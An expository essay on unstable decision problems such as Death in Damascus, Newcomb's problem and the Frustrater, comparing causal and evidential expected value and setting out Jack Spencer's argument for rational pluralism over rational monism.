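# Rational monism versus rational pluralism in unstable decision problems

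## Unstable decision problems and the question of one standard or several

An unstable decision problem is, roughly, a choice in which the option that looks best stops looking best once the agent expects to take it. Decision theorists, who study what it is rational to choose under uncertainty, have argued about such problems since the late 1970s. The debate bears on whether a rational agent always maximizes the same thing. Most theories of rational choice assume so, but the philosopher Jack Spencer (2019) denies it in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, largely because of unstable problems.

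### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the best-known example in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow". The man can stay where he is or ride to Aleppo overnight. Death works from an appointment book, and the man dies if and only if the book correctly states which city he will be in. Whoever keeps the book filled in the entry weeks ago, using highly reliable predictions. The man knows all of this except which city the book names. (The story is far older than decision theory; Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces versions of it to the ninth century.)

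Suppose the man leans towards Aleppo. Since the predictions are good, his leaning is evidence that the book lists Aleppo, so Damascus now looks safer. If he swings back to Damascus, that is evidence that the book lists Damascus, and Aleppo looks safer. Armendt stresses that the man's only new information comes from his own deliberation.

The man might try to escape the instability by tossing a coin, because a 50–50 mixture of the two acts does not undermine itself as each act does alone. Paul Weirich ruled this out by stipulating that if the man randomizes, Death will know and will find him wherever he is. Armendt regards a ban of this kind as a restrictive condition imposed from outside, but he also warns against "solving" a problem by adding options to it. In what follows, the man has to pick a city without randomizing.

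Unstable decision problems don't need a supernatural predictor either. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow imagines a time traveller who wants to save the library of Alexandria. One of two Roman generals has orders to start the fire, she can stop only one of them, and she knows from her history books that the library burns. So if she stops the general on the left, the one on the right had the orders, and vice versa. Whichever general she stops, stopping the other would have been better.

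### Expected value and conditional expected value

Spencer represents a decision problem by four items, ⟨C, u, A, K⟩. C is the agent's credence function, which gives her degree of confidence in each proposition, from 0 to 1. Her utility function, u, assigns each possible world a number for how desirable she finds it. A is the set of her options, the mutually exclusive propositions that she can make true by deciding. K is the set of dependency hypotheses, David Lewis's term for full statements of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does. In Death in Damascus, two dependency hypotheses matter, "the book says Damascus" and "the book says Aleppo". An option a and a dependency hypothesis k together settle everything she cares about, so the pair has a single utility, u(ak).

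There are then two natural ways to average an option's utilities:

U(a) = Σ C(k) u(ak)

V(a) = Σ C(k|a) u(ak)

Both sums run over every k in K. U is the option's expected value, weighted by the agent's current credences. V is its conditional expected value, weighted by her credences given that she chooses a. Gibbard and Harper thought of V as measuring how welcome the news of the choice would be, and of U as measuring how effectively the choice serves the agent's goals. Causal decision theorists maximize U, and evidential decision theorists maximize V.

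The two agree about most everyday choices but disagree about Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take it alone, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

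| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let a dollar be worth one unit of utility, and let the predictor be right 99% of the time. Taking the opaque box alone has a V of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Taking both has a V of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000. So the evidential decision theorist takes one box. At these stakes, taking one box has the higher V whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

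U gives the opposite ranking. If q is the agent's credence that the million is in the box, taking one box has a U of 1,000,000q and taking both has a U of 1,000,000q + 1,000. The difference is $1,000 whatever q is, which reflects that taking both boxes *causally dominates* taking one. An option causally dominates another if it does better under every dependency hypothesis to which the agent gives some credence.

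The restriction to dependency hypotheses is needed because dominance reasoning can lead to absurd conclusions without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. His mistake is to treat the result as settled when studying would help him pass. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor acted yesterday, so nothing the agent does today can change whether the money is in the box.

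The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality, because given what is already in the boxes, a one-boxer would have had $1,000 more by taking both. Spencer is convinced that rationality requires taking both boxes, so he rejects V as the general standard. A committed one-boxer can reject this step and keep V as her single standard, which is stable in Damascus.

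### What makes a problem unstable

Give survival a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, and let the appointment book be right 99% of the time whichever city the man picks. Suppose he is 80% confident that he will stay. His credence that the book says Damascus is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794. Staying saves him only if the book says Aleppo, so U(stay) = 0.206 and U(flee) = 0.794. By the standard of expected value he should flee, and by a wide margin. But if he takes this to heart and comes to expect that he will flee, the margin shrinks and then reverses. With p for his credence that he will stay, U(stay) = 0.99 − 0.98p and U(flee) = 0.01 + 0.98p:

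| Credence that he will stay | U(stay) | U(flee) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.206 | 0.794 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.794 | 0.206 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The V of each city stays at 0.01 however confident he is of going to either, because his chance of surviving in a city, given that he goes there, is 0.01.

That tie comes from the symmetry of the story. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) breaks it by valuing survival at 10 and subtracting 1 for the journey. With a 99% reliable prediction, staying now has a V of 0.1 and fleeing a V of −0.9, so the evidential decision theorist stays. U still favors whichever option the man is certain he won't take. If he is certain he will stay, fleeing has a U of 8.9 against 0.1 for staying; if he is certain he will flee, staying has a U of 9.9 against −0.9 for fleeing.

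Three definitions from Spencer make the phenomenon precise. Write Cᵃ for the agent's credences conditional on her choosing a.

- An option a is *ratifiable* if it maximizes U when Cᵃ supplies the credences.
- An option a *stably maximizes* a quantity if it maximizes that quantity both on her present credences C and on Cᵃ.
- A decision problem is *unstable* if no option in it stably maximizes U, and stable otherwise.

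Newcomb's problem is stable, since taking both boxes maximizes U on any credences whatever. In Death in Damascus neither city is ratifiable, as the top and bottom rows of the table show, and the problem is therefore unstable for every value of p. This includes p = 0.5, where both options maximize U. (That state is a deliberational equilibrium: further calculation of expected value gives the man no reason to change his credences about what he will do.)

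It is easy to run ratifiability and stable maximization together, and they do come apart. Ratifiability concerns only what would be best on the supposition that the agent chooses the option. An option can pass that test and still be a bad bet on the credences she has. Take Three Shells, which Spencer adapts from Brian Skyrms. The agent picks one of three shells, whose contents depend on what a reliable predictor expected her to pick:

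| | Predictor expected A | Predictor expected B | Predictor expected C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell A | $5 | $0 | $0 |
| Shell B | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| Shell C | $0 | $10 | $9 |

If we treat the predictor as practically infallible, A is ratifiable, because on the supposition that she picks A, A is worth 5 and the other shells nothing. B is not ratifiable, because on the supposition that she picks B, C is worth 10 and B only 9. C is not ratifiable either, because on the supposition that she picks C, B is worth 10 and C only 9. If she thinks she is equally likely to pick any of the three, U(A) is about 1.67, while U(B) and U(C) are each about 6.33. The only ratifiable option therefore falls far short of the maximum U, which B and C share. Her problem is unstable even though it contains a ratifiable option.

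If only her credences change, so that she is 70% confident of picking A and divides the rest evenly, U(A) rises to 3.5 and U for each of the other two shells falls to 2.85. Shell A now stably maximizes U, so the problem is stable. Whether a problem is stable therefore depends on the agent's credences about her own choice as well as on the payoffs.

The word "unstable" has a second use in this literature. Gallow applies it to theories, calling causal decision theory unstable because its verdicts can change as the agent changes her mind about what she will do. He explains why this bothers people with the case of a man who is 80% confident that he will stay in Damascus. The theory permits the man to flee, but if he does, he learns that he is fleeing, and fleeing is then irrational by the same theory. Gallow doubts that a permission that lapses whenever someone uses it was ever a permission.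 Armendt sees no defect, because the man's beliefs changed and the right evaluation of his options changed with them.

Both sides assume that people have credences about their own choices while they are still making them. Isaac Levi denied this. He held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so an agent who is still deciding has no degree of belief about what she will do. If Levi is right, the man in Damascus has no self-prediction from which to draw conclusions about the book, and the verdicts do not swing. James Joyce answered that a deliberator may sensibly assign probabilities to any events, including her own acts. On his account, one method of measuring those probabilities fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bet on one's own future act may change how likely one is to perform it, as a thermometer may warm or cool the liquid it measures. Spencer's set-up fits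 Joyce's view, since C in that set-up covers every proposition, including those about what the agent will do.

### Monism and pluralism

In one sense, the man in Damascus should obviously go wherever Death is not. Spencer uses a case he calls Boxes like Miners to distinguish this sense from the one at issue. An agent must take one of three opaque boxes. She knows that the middle box holds $9 and that one of the outer boxes holds $10 and the other nothing, but she thinks each outer box is equally likely to hold the $10. In fact, the $10 is in the right-hand box.

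She must *objectively* take the right-hand box, because it actually has the most in it, but she must *rationally* take the middle one, which has an expected value of 9 against 5 for each of the others. Rational permission depends on what the agent believes and wants, whatever the facts turn out to be. Rationality requires her to take the middle box even though she knows for certain that it is not the best of the three. So an option's rational permissibility does not depend on its having the highest actual value, or even some chance of the highest actual value.

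Spencer approaches the question as a consequentialist, by which he means someone who holds that only the realization of value fundamentally matters. On this view, facts about value have to explain facts about what a person may or must do. An option is objectively permissible because it maximizes actual value. Spencer assumes that rational permission works in the same general way, so that any rationally permissible option is permissible because it maximizes some quantity or other. (Strictly, he requires stable maximization.) This substantial assumption rules out the view that an option can be permissible by being good enough, and someone who thinks that some requirements of rationality have nothing to do with value will not accept his consequentialist starting point.

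Given the assumption, there must be a rule that assigns to each decision problem the quantity whose maximization makes options permissible in it. *Rational monism* is the view that this rule assigns the same quantity to every problem. Causal decision theorists who say that the quantity is always U are monists, and so are evidential decision theorists who say that it is always V. So is anyone who says that it is always the value of the worst possible outcome, or always an expected value adjusted for risk in the way Lara Buchak proposes. *Rational pluralism* is the view that the rule assigns different quantities to different problems. Maximizing U might make an option permissible in one problem, while in another U might be irrelevant and maximizing a different quantity might make an option permissible. For now, Spencer restricts the dispute to ideal agents, who have unlimited powers of introspection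 and deduction.

Because these definitions use the word "makes", a monist must do more than find a quantity whose maximization happens to coincide with rational permission in every case. On consequentialist terms, she must also explain why maximizing that quantity should matter if value is all that fundamentally matters. A pluralist must explain the same for each quantity he uses, and must also say when each one applies.

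Monists and pluralists disagree about the number of standards of rational choice, not the number of options a rational agent may choose from. In the symmetric version of Death in Damascus, a monist about V permits both cities, because they tie at 0.01. A pluralist who used U for Newcomb's problem and V for Khan's asymmetric version of Death in Damascus would permit only taking both boxes in the first and only staying in Damascus in the second.

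That pair of verdicts appeals to many people, but neither of the two familiar monisms yields both. V requires staying in Khan's version, but it also requires giving up $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. U requires taking both boxes, but it also requires the man to flee whenever he is confident that he will stay. A monist who wants to keep U must either explain why its shifting verdicts are acceptable or show that a man who deliberates properly would never act on them.

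## Attempts to keep expected value as the only standard

### The Psychopath Button

In the symmetric version of Death in Damascus, the two cities are equally bad options, so it may matter little if a theory's recommendation switches between them. In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan presented harder cases, in which one option seems plainly foolish. In his Psychopath Button case, Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without psychopaths, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button, and he would far rather live among psychopaths than die.

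Purely for illustration, let pressing be worth 10 if Paul is not a psychopath and −90 if he is, and let refraining be worth 0 either way. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.95 given that he presses and 0.05 given that he refrains. Pressing doesn't turn anyone into a psychopath, so U depends on q, his present credence that he is one:

U(press) = 10(1 − q) − 90q = 10 − 100q

If Paul is sure he will refrain, q is 0.05 and pressing has a U of 5, which is higher than the U of refraining. The V of pressing is 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 90 = −85.

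Egan thinks it irrational to press. He objects, in a line Armendt quotes, that causal decision theory sanctions "the action that one confidently expects will cause the worse outcome". Armendt replies, as he does about Damascus, that what the theory recommends changes with Paul's beliefs, and that once Paul confidently expects pressing to kill him, refraining has the higher U. In Armendt's view, Egan's intuition comes from deliberating for one step and then stopping for no good reason. If Paul went on, he would notice that his new reluctance to press is evidence that he is not a psychopath, and pressing would look attractive again.

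Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases give no reason to reject causal decision theory beyond any that Newcomb's problem already gives. But they differ from Newcomb's problem in at least one way. An agent who takes both boxes still thinks, as she takes them, that she is doing better than she would have done by taking one, whereas Paul can't think, as he presses, that he is doing better than he would have done by not pressing.

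### Deliberation and its resting point

If stopping after one step is arbitrary, we need to know where deliberation would end if it went on. Brian Skyrms built the standard model of this process. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, breaks it into four steps:

1. The agent computes the U of each option on her present credences.
2. She raises her credence that she will take the option with the highest U.
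3. She updates her credences about the prediction, or about the trait, to match.
4. She repeats this until her credences stop changing.

The model leaves open how far she moves in step 2. Suppose Paul raises his credence that he will press by one percentage point for every unit by which pressing beats refraining. Writing p for that credence, q = 0.05 + 0.9p. If he starts out certain that he will refrain, the first rounds go like this:

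| Round | Credence that he will press | Credence that he is a psychopath | U(press) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.0995 | 0.05 |
| Limit | 0.056 | 0.1 | 0 |

He stops where q is 0.1 and the two options tie at 0. If he moved by two percentage points per unit instead, he would overshoot. His credence that he will press would go from 0 to 10%, back to 2%, up to 8.4% and so on, swinging around the same point by less each time. Armendt notes that rules of this kind avoid such swings if they work continuously.

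Paul therefore never firmly resolves to press. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz concludes that, under causal decision theory, Paul should become undecided about what to do and unsure whether he is a psychopath, rather than press.

### What to do at a tie

Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both think that a rational agent acts only from equilibrium, but for different reasons. Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational person is in equilibrium all along, and that the step-by-step model only helps us see that such a state exists. He treats the equilibrium credences as a mixed decision, so on his view Paul decides to press with a probability of 1 in 18 and otherwise to refrain.

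Arntzenius's motive, in *No Regrets* (2007), is the principle that a decision is irrational if the person making it can already tell that she will come to regret it. If Paul resolved outright to press or to refrain, he could foresee wishing he had done the other. The mixed decision avoids this regret because, in equilibrium, neither pure option looks better to him than the mixture.

Joyce starts from the rule that an agent must consider all free information relevant to her choice before making it. In an unstable problem, she keeps gaining such information from her own leanings until she reaches equilibrium, where options tie in expected value. She may then pick any of the tied options, using any tie-breaker. She will have grounds to regret whichever she picks, but Joyce does not fault her for this, and Armendt agrees, since no pure option in an unstable problem is immune to regret.

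In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) also tentatively prefers Joyce's account, arguing that in many of these cases the mixed decision depends on miscalculating expected value.

Neither account gives the verdict Egan wanted, that Paul should not press. On the figures above, if Paul presses, he will come to expect a loss of 85 compared with refraining. If he refrains, he will come to expect that he has missed a gain of 5. The first regret is much larger, but the tie at equilibrium does not reflect the difference. Joyce would let Paul press, and on Arntzenius's account Paul presses one time in eighteen. These results may satisfy someone who finds pressing merely risky, but will not satisfy someone who finds it crazy.

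Armendt does not require the agent to reach an equilibrium. He thinks she should maximize U using whatever credences she has when she stops deliberating, and that she may well stop early if further thought has significant drawbacks. He also doubts that people could find the equilibrium in most asymmetric problems. In the version of Death in Damascus where the journey lowers the payoff by 1, the equilibrium is a credence of about 0.449 that the man will flee. Khan gives 0.474, but her payoffs and her 99% reliable prediction yield the lower figure. In practice, Armendt advises agents to recognize the type of problem and "just pick".

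In some problems, deliberation may have no stable end point. Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria* (2021) treats indecision as a real state of mind that eventually causes one act or another, with chances that match the agent's leanings. If death is worth −10 and survival 0, Skyrms's model values perfect indecision between Damascus and Aleppo at −5, the average of the values of going to each city. But if Death can foresee how the man's indecision will resolve, staying undecided means certain death and is worth −10, while going straight to either city looks like an even chance of survival, worth −5. So he should stop being undecided, but as soon as he settles on a city, the other one looks better. Schwarz's earlier post *Dicing with death* reaches the same result for a variant by Arif Ahmed in which the man can pay a small fee to let an unpredictable coin choose the city.

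Gallow objected, in a comment on the 2021 post, that a fixed-point theorem guarantees an equilibrium however one lists the options. He added that if indecision is itself an option, the theory both requires and forbids it. Schwarz agreed that indecision is not a further option, but insisted that any theory that recommends it must take its drawbacks into account. He is unsure what to say about these problems. He considers that every choice in them might be irrational, that decision theory might give no verdict, that it might be indeterminate what is permissible, or that some backup rule might apply. A backup rule would be a second standard of rational choice, so a monist about U cannot simply adopt one.

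### The Frustrater

Equilibrium at least delivers a sensible-looking shrug in Death in Damascus, where the man has nothing better to do than pick a city. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2019), describe a problem in which the agent does have something better to do. She can take an envelope containing $40, or box A, or box B. The boxes hold $100 between them, and a reliable predictor who likes to frustrate people has distributed it:

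| | Frustrater predicted A | Frustrater predicted B | Frustrater predicted the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

As in Damascus, she cannot escape by randomizing. Spencer and Wells hold that rationality requires her to take the envelope. U can never favor it. Let a, b and e be her credences in the three predictions, in the order of the columns. Then

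U(A) = 100b + 50e

U(B) = 100a + 50e

U(A) + U(B) = 100(a + b + e) = 100

Whatever her credences, at least one box must therefore have a U of 50 or more, while the envelope has a U of 40.

Deliberation does not help. As she leans towards the envelope, it seems more likely that each box holds $50, and as she leans towards one box, the other looks better. She ends up evenly split between the boxes and certain not to take the envelope, with a U-value of 50 for each box and 40 for the envelope. Yet if the Frustrater is right 90% of the time and his errors are evenly spread, the V of each box is only 7.5, so an agent who follows Joyce will pick a box and usually get nothing.

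One-boxers in Newcomb's problem also point out that they end up richer. The reply that the set-up rewards irrationality is weaker here, because everyone who faces the Frustrater chooses from the same $140 in total, although the split varies. Spencer and Wells also give an everyday version, in which a commuter chooses between two highways and a ferry. Each day, one highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is far slower, but the faster highway is not always the same one. Because commuters think alike, whichever highway she takes is probably the slow one.

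### Two Rooms

Causal decision theorists can refuse to share the intuition about the envelope, and many do. Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory* (2021), tries to get past this by deriving a contradiction with a principle that they should accept. He says that a decision *guarantees* a sum if the agent knows of some particular option in it that would yield that sum, and that it *forces* a sum if she knows that every option would. His Guaranteed Principle is that a rational agent always strictly prefers a decision that guarantees some amount to a decision that forces a smaller amount. (He assumes agents who care only about money and value each dollar equally.)

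The argument for the principle starts with a decision in which the agent must take $40, then adds further options. A rational agent never minds having more options, since she will take a new one only if it is at least as choiceworthy. She also prefers being forced to take $40 to being forced to take $35. By transitivity, she prefers the enlarged decision to the forced $35. The principle applies only to agents who know they are rational, because someone who expects to choose badly can have good reasons to limit her options.

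Now let an agent choose between two rooms. She gets $35 in Room 1, and in Room 2 she faces the Frustrater. Room 2 guarantees $40, so by the principle she should prefer it. But suppose she knows that she always maximizes U. Then she is certain that she would take one of the boxes in Room 2, and she expects that it would be an empty one. If the Frustrater is almost infallible, entering Room 2 has a U of about 0. Spencer also works through a milder case. She gives a credence of 0.4 to all the money being in A, 0.4 to its all being in B, and 0.2 to an even split, and she thinks that if one box is empty she has an 80% chance of picking it. Then the U of Room 2 is

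0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26

and she takes the $35.

Room 2 is worth 26 from outside, even though some option in it always has a U of at least 50. Solomon explains that U holds the prediction fixed when the agent compares the options open to her now. From outside the room, however, her choice of box is an uncertain future event that is correlated with the prediction.

Spencer does not think this agent is wrong to prefer Room 1, since $35 is a good deal given what she would do in Room 2. Her mistake is being disposed to take a box, and a rational agent would not have to protect herself from her own dispositions in this way.

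A causal decision theorist might say that the agent should evaluate whole plans, such as "enter Room 2 and take A". Some such plan always has a U of at least 50, so she would enter Room 2 and satisfy the principle. Spencer replies that these plans are not options, because at the door she can only decide which room to enter. Even if they were options, the plan would end with her taking a box, so she would satisfy the principle but lose the $35.

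Spencer thinks perfectly rational agents can be exploited, in the sense of ending up with less than they could have guaranteed themselves, so he does not simply object that she walks away with $35 when a course of action worth a sure $40 was open to her. His example, Ahmed's Insurance, begins with a variant of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $10, and an opaque box holds $50 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take it alone, or a $50 debt if he expected her to take both. After choosing, but before looking, she must choose between two bets on whether he was right. The first wins her $25 if he was right and loses her $75 if he was wrong. The second wins her $75 if he was wrong and loses her $25 if he was right.

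Taking one box and betting against the predictor yields a sure $25. Taking both boxes and betting on him yields a sure loss of $15. An agent who maximizes U may well take the sure loss. She knows that she will later bet on the predictor, as any sane person would. If she thinks the $50 and the debt equally likely, one box then has a U of −25 and both boxes have a U of −15. Spencer finds neither her choice of boxes nor her later bet irrational. He compares her earlier and later selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, who each act sensibly but do badly as a pair. In Two Rooms, however, her choice cannot be blamed on a conflict between the two selves. If she thinks that A and B are equally likely to hold the $100, both selves value the courses of action in Room 2 at 50, 50 and 40, and both value Room 1 at 35.

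A causal decision theorist can still reject the Guaranteed Principle and say that even a rational agent may want fewer options when a predictor has prepared for her choices. But the claim that a rational agent never minds having more options is hard to give up, especially for someone who thinks U measures how well an option serves the agent's goals.

### Risk aversion

Solomon offers causal decision theorists a way to take the envelope. The envelope is the only safe option, he observes, so perhaps people who favor it are simply averse to risk. Lara Buchak's theory allows for this. It values a gamble by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For box A, the worst outcome is $0, the agent gets at least $50 unless the Frustrater predicted A, and she gets $100 if he predicted B. So the risk-weighted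 value of A is

50 × r(e + b) + 50 × r(b)

Solomon uses r(p) = p². If she gives a credence of 0.5 to the prediction that she takes the envelope and 0.25 to each of the other two predictions, each box is worth 31.25 and the envelope is worth more.

The envelope does not keep the highest expected value. If she becomes certain that she will take it, and the Frustrater is right 90% of the time, each box is worth 50 × (0.95² + 0.05²) = 45.25, which is more than the envelope's 40. When Solomon lets her deliberate, she settles where all three options have equal expected value, with a credence of about 0.85 that she will take the envelope and 0.07 for each box. He is content with this, because he thinks only the evidential reasoning that causal decision theorists reject could make the envelope compulsory for everyone.

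He also thinks the reply solves Two Rooms, since an agent who will take the envelope can expect $40 in Room 2. This fails on his own figures. At the tie she has about a 13% chance of taking an empty box, and if she weighs that prospect with the same risk function, Room 2 is worth only about $30, so she takes the $35 and violates the Guaranteed Principle. The reply works better for a more risk-averse agent. With r(p) = p⁵, she prefers the envelope even when she is certain she will take it. But the reply gets weaker as the Frustrater becomes more reliable, because it requires the agent to be more risk-averse. If he is right 99% of the time, the exponent has to be about 45. Yet his greater reliability, if anything, strengthens the case for the envelope.

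Risk aversion also fails to explain a companion case, Spencer and Wells's Semi-Frustrater. The agent presses a white or a black button, with either hand, and gets the contents of the connected box. One box holds $100 and the other nothing, and a predictor has tried to put the money in the box connected to the button she won't press. He is 90% reliable about right-handed presses and no better than chance about left-handed ones. Pressing with the right hand earns a $5 bonus. Left-handed presses have a V of 50 and right-handed ones a V of 15, and Spencer and Wells say that she must use her left hand. But whichever button she presses, using her right hand gets her exactly $5 more, so no attitude to risk can justify using her left. A causal decision theorist will probably treat this case like Newcomb's problem and tell her to use her right hand. That is consistent, but something other than risk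 aversion must then explain why so many people would use their left.

Causal decision theorists can use Solomon's diagnosis differently if they think risk aversion is irrational once utilities reflect how much each dollar matters. They can then dismiss the envelope's appeal as a familiar error. Solomon admits that this does not obviously dispose of the intuition against entering Room 1. These theorists may have to accept that verdict as another case in which causal decision theory leads to inconsistency over time.

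### Unspecific evidence

Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, questions whether the agent should have the credences that the U-values require. If a stranger pulls toothpaste, a live jellyfish and more toothpaste out of a bag, it would be silly to assign a precise probability to the next item's being toothpaste. Borchert thinks the Frustrater's prediction is like this. A long track record might justify precise credences about the prediction *given* each choice, but it does not justify a precise unconditional credence about what the Frustrater predicted. Without such a credence, U(A) and U(B) are undefined, so causal decision theory gives no verdict in the Frustrater case and does not rule out taking the envelope.

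Even if the envelope would lose to another option on any precise credences, Borchert shows that this isn't enough to rule it out. Suppose option 1 pays $10 in both of two possible states. Option 2 pays $11 in the first state and nothing in the second, and option 3 does the reverse. In each state, another option pays more than option 1, yet option 1 is the sensible choice unless the agent is very confident about the state.

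The more serious objection is that she could work out precise credences about the prediction from her credences about her own choice. Borchert's response is close to Levi's view that deliberation crowds out prediction, though he needs only a weak version of it. He finds it absurd for an agent to take box B because she is confident that she will take box A. But Joyce can answer that the agent would be relying on evidence about where the money is, and that her expectation about her own choice is only how she got that evidence. Much of Borchert's reply depends on who is right. If she may use such credences, each box has a precise U of 50 once she is sure that she will take the envelope.

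In Two Rooms, if causal decision theory leaves Room 2 without a value, it does not favor Room 1, but it also does not yield the preference for Room 2 that the Guaranteed Principle requires. Borchert considers supplementing the theory with a rule for agents whose credences are imprecise. One such rule permits any option that maximizes U on at least one of the credence functions compatible with the evidence, but it still excludes the envelope. Another, Γ-Maximin, selects the option whose lowest U on any of those functions is highest. It can select the envelope, whose lowest U is 40, since the lowest U of a box may be close to 0. Borchert acknowledges that this rule can lead agents to refuse free information.

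Adopting Γ-Maximin need not make someone a pluralist. If only one credence function fits the evidence, the lowest U is just U, so a monist could use the lowest U as her standard in every case. But she would have given up the original standard of expected value, and her new one would still require any agent in the Frustrater who was entitled to precise credences to take a box.

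## Spencer's case against every single standard

Spencer argues that a monist who gives up U because of the Frustrater won't find another quantity to replace it. His argument starts from the Semi-Frustrater, a case where the option that seems rational is causally dominated.

### The Semi-Frustrater

In Spencer's version of the case, the agent points to the white box or the black box instead of pressing a button. As before, the predictor has tried to put the $100 in the box she won't choose, and she earns an extra $5 for using her right hand. His predictions are still 90% reliable for right-handed choices and no better than chance for left-handed ones.

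| | $100 is in the white box | $100 is in the black box |
|---|---|---|
| Left hand, white | $100 | $0 |
| Right hand, white | $105 | $5 |
| Left hand, black | $0 | $100 |
| Right hand, black | $5 | $105 |

In both columns, the right hand earns $5 more than the left hand does at the same box, so each right-handed option causally dominates its left-handed twin. V favors the left hand all the same:

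V(right hand, either box) = 0.1 × 105 + 0.9 × 5 = 15

V(left hand, either box) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

The problem is unstable. If the agent expects to point to the white box with her right hand, she thinks the money is probably in the black box, and pointing to that box with her right hand has a U of 95, compared with 15 for pointing to the white one. If she expects to use her left hand, she thinks the two boxes are equally likely to hold the money, and switching hands would gain her $5.

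Spencer's verdict that the chooser must use her left hand looks to a causal decision theorist like the one-boxer's mistake, since in both cases people who choose dominated options end up richer. Spencer and Wells reply that, as in the Frustrater, everyone chooses from the same total, here $105. This won't persuade someone who thinks it irrational to throw away a certain $5. But a right-handed pointer differs from a two-boxer. Like Paul in the Psychopath Button, she expects that she would have done much better by choosing differently, because the other box would have paid her $80 more on average.

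### What happens when options disappear

If Spencer is right about the Semi-Frustrater, it is sometimes permissible to choose a dominated option. He also holds that if one option dominates *all* the others, as taking both boxes does in Newcomb's problem, the agent must choose it. He uses these two claims to derive a result about what he calls independent quantities. A quantity is independent if its ranking of two options never depends on which other options are available. Height is independent, since whether one person is taller than another doesn't depend on who else is in the room. U and V are also independent, as are most of the quantities that monists have proposed.

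The proof, which draws on work by Arif Ahmed, goes as follows:

1. Suppose that maximizing some independent quantity Q always makes options permissible.
2. In the Semi-Frustrater, the agent may point to the white box with her left hand. That option therefore maximizes Q, and its Q-value is at least as high as that of pointing there with her right hand.
3. Now remove the black box from the choice, so that she can only point to the white box, with either hand. Since Q is independent, the left hand still has at least as high a Q-value as the right. So she may still use her left hand.
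4. But using her right hand now dominates her only other option, so she must use her right hand. This contradicts step 3.

Therefore, no independent quantity can be the single standard. The proof also refutes the principle that the economist Amartya Sen called Alpha, under which a permissible option stays permissible if the agent loses some of the other options.

Neither of the familiar monists has to accept this. A defender of U denies that a dominated option is ever permissible, and a defender of V denies that the agent must always choose an option that dominates all the others. The result matters to people who want to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and also use their left hand in the Semi-Frustrater, because they can't get both verdicts by devising another independent quantity.

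Step 3 also assumes that pointing left-handed to the white box remains the same option when the black box is no longer available. If the predictor had foreseen that the agent could only point to the white box, he would have left it empty, and her choice of hand would have given her no evidence about its contents. Spencer therefore adopts a test from Gallow in a note to the published version. Under this test, an option survives a restriction if some remaining option has the same utility under every dependency hypothesis and gives the agent the same conditional credences in those hypotheses.

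The note then describes a more complicated case that is meant to pass the test. The predictor distributes the money as before, but he also predicts which hand the agent would use if she had to point to a box he selected. If he predicted her right hand, he selected the empty box. If he predicted her left, he selected a box by coin toss. He selected the white box, and his predictions about her hand are 90% reliable.

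These figures don't quite meet the test, which requires the white box to have a 10% chance of holding the $100 given that she uses her right hand and a 50% chance given that she uses her left. If she has no other reason to favor either box, the chances are 5% and 45%. The case is easy to repair by having the predictor select the full box 5% of the time when he predicted her right hand and 55% of the time when he predicted her left. The credences then match, and the proof works.

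### Putting ratifiable options first

A monist can respond by choosing a quantity that does depend on the alternatives. In the best-known proposal, Richard Jeffrey's, the agent should choose the ratifiable option with the highest V. If no option is ratifiable, she should choose the option with the highest V overall.

This rule gives all the verdicts Spencer wants in the cases so far. Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable option in Newcomb's problem. No option is ratifiable in the Frustrater or the Semi-Frustrater, so V selects the envelope in the first and the left hand in the second. If the agent can point only to the white box, using her right hand is the only ratifiable option.

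The rule has two stages, but Spencer shows how to turn it into the maximization of a single quantity:

J(a) = arctan(V(a))/π + r(a)

Here r(a) is ½ if a is ratifiable and −½ if it is not. The arctangent term maps every V-value to a number between −½ and ½ without changing their order. Ratifiable options therefore always have positive J-values, and unratifiable options have negative ones.

Three Shells is his counterexample. Only shell A is ratifiable, so its J-value is about 0.94, while shells B and C each have one of about −0.04. The rule tells the agent to take A whatever she expects to do. Let p be her credence that she will pick A, and let her divide the rest evenly between B and C:

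U(A) = 5p

U(B) = U(C) = 9.5(1 − p)

A maximizes U only if p is at least 0.66. If p is 0.1, A has a U of 0.5 and each of the other shells has a U of 8.55. Spencer thinks the agent must take A if she is confident that she will, and must not take it otherwise. Further deliberation would not lead her to A either. If she starts with equal credence in taking each shell and shifts her credence towards whichever has the highest U, she ends up split between B and C, each of which then has a U of 9.5.

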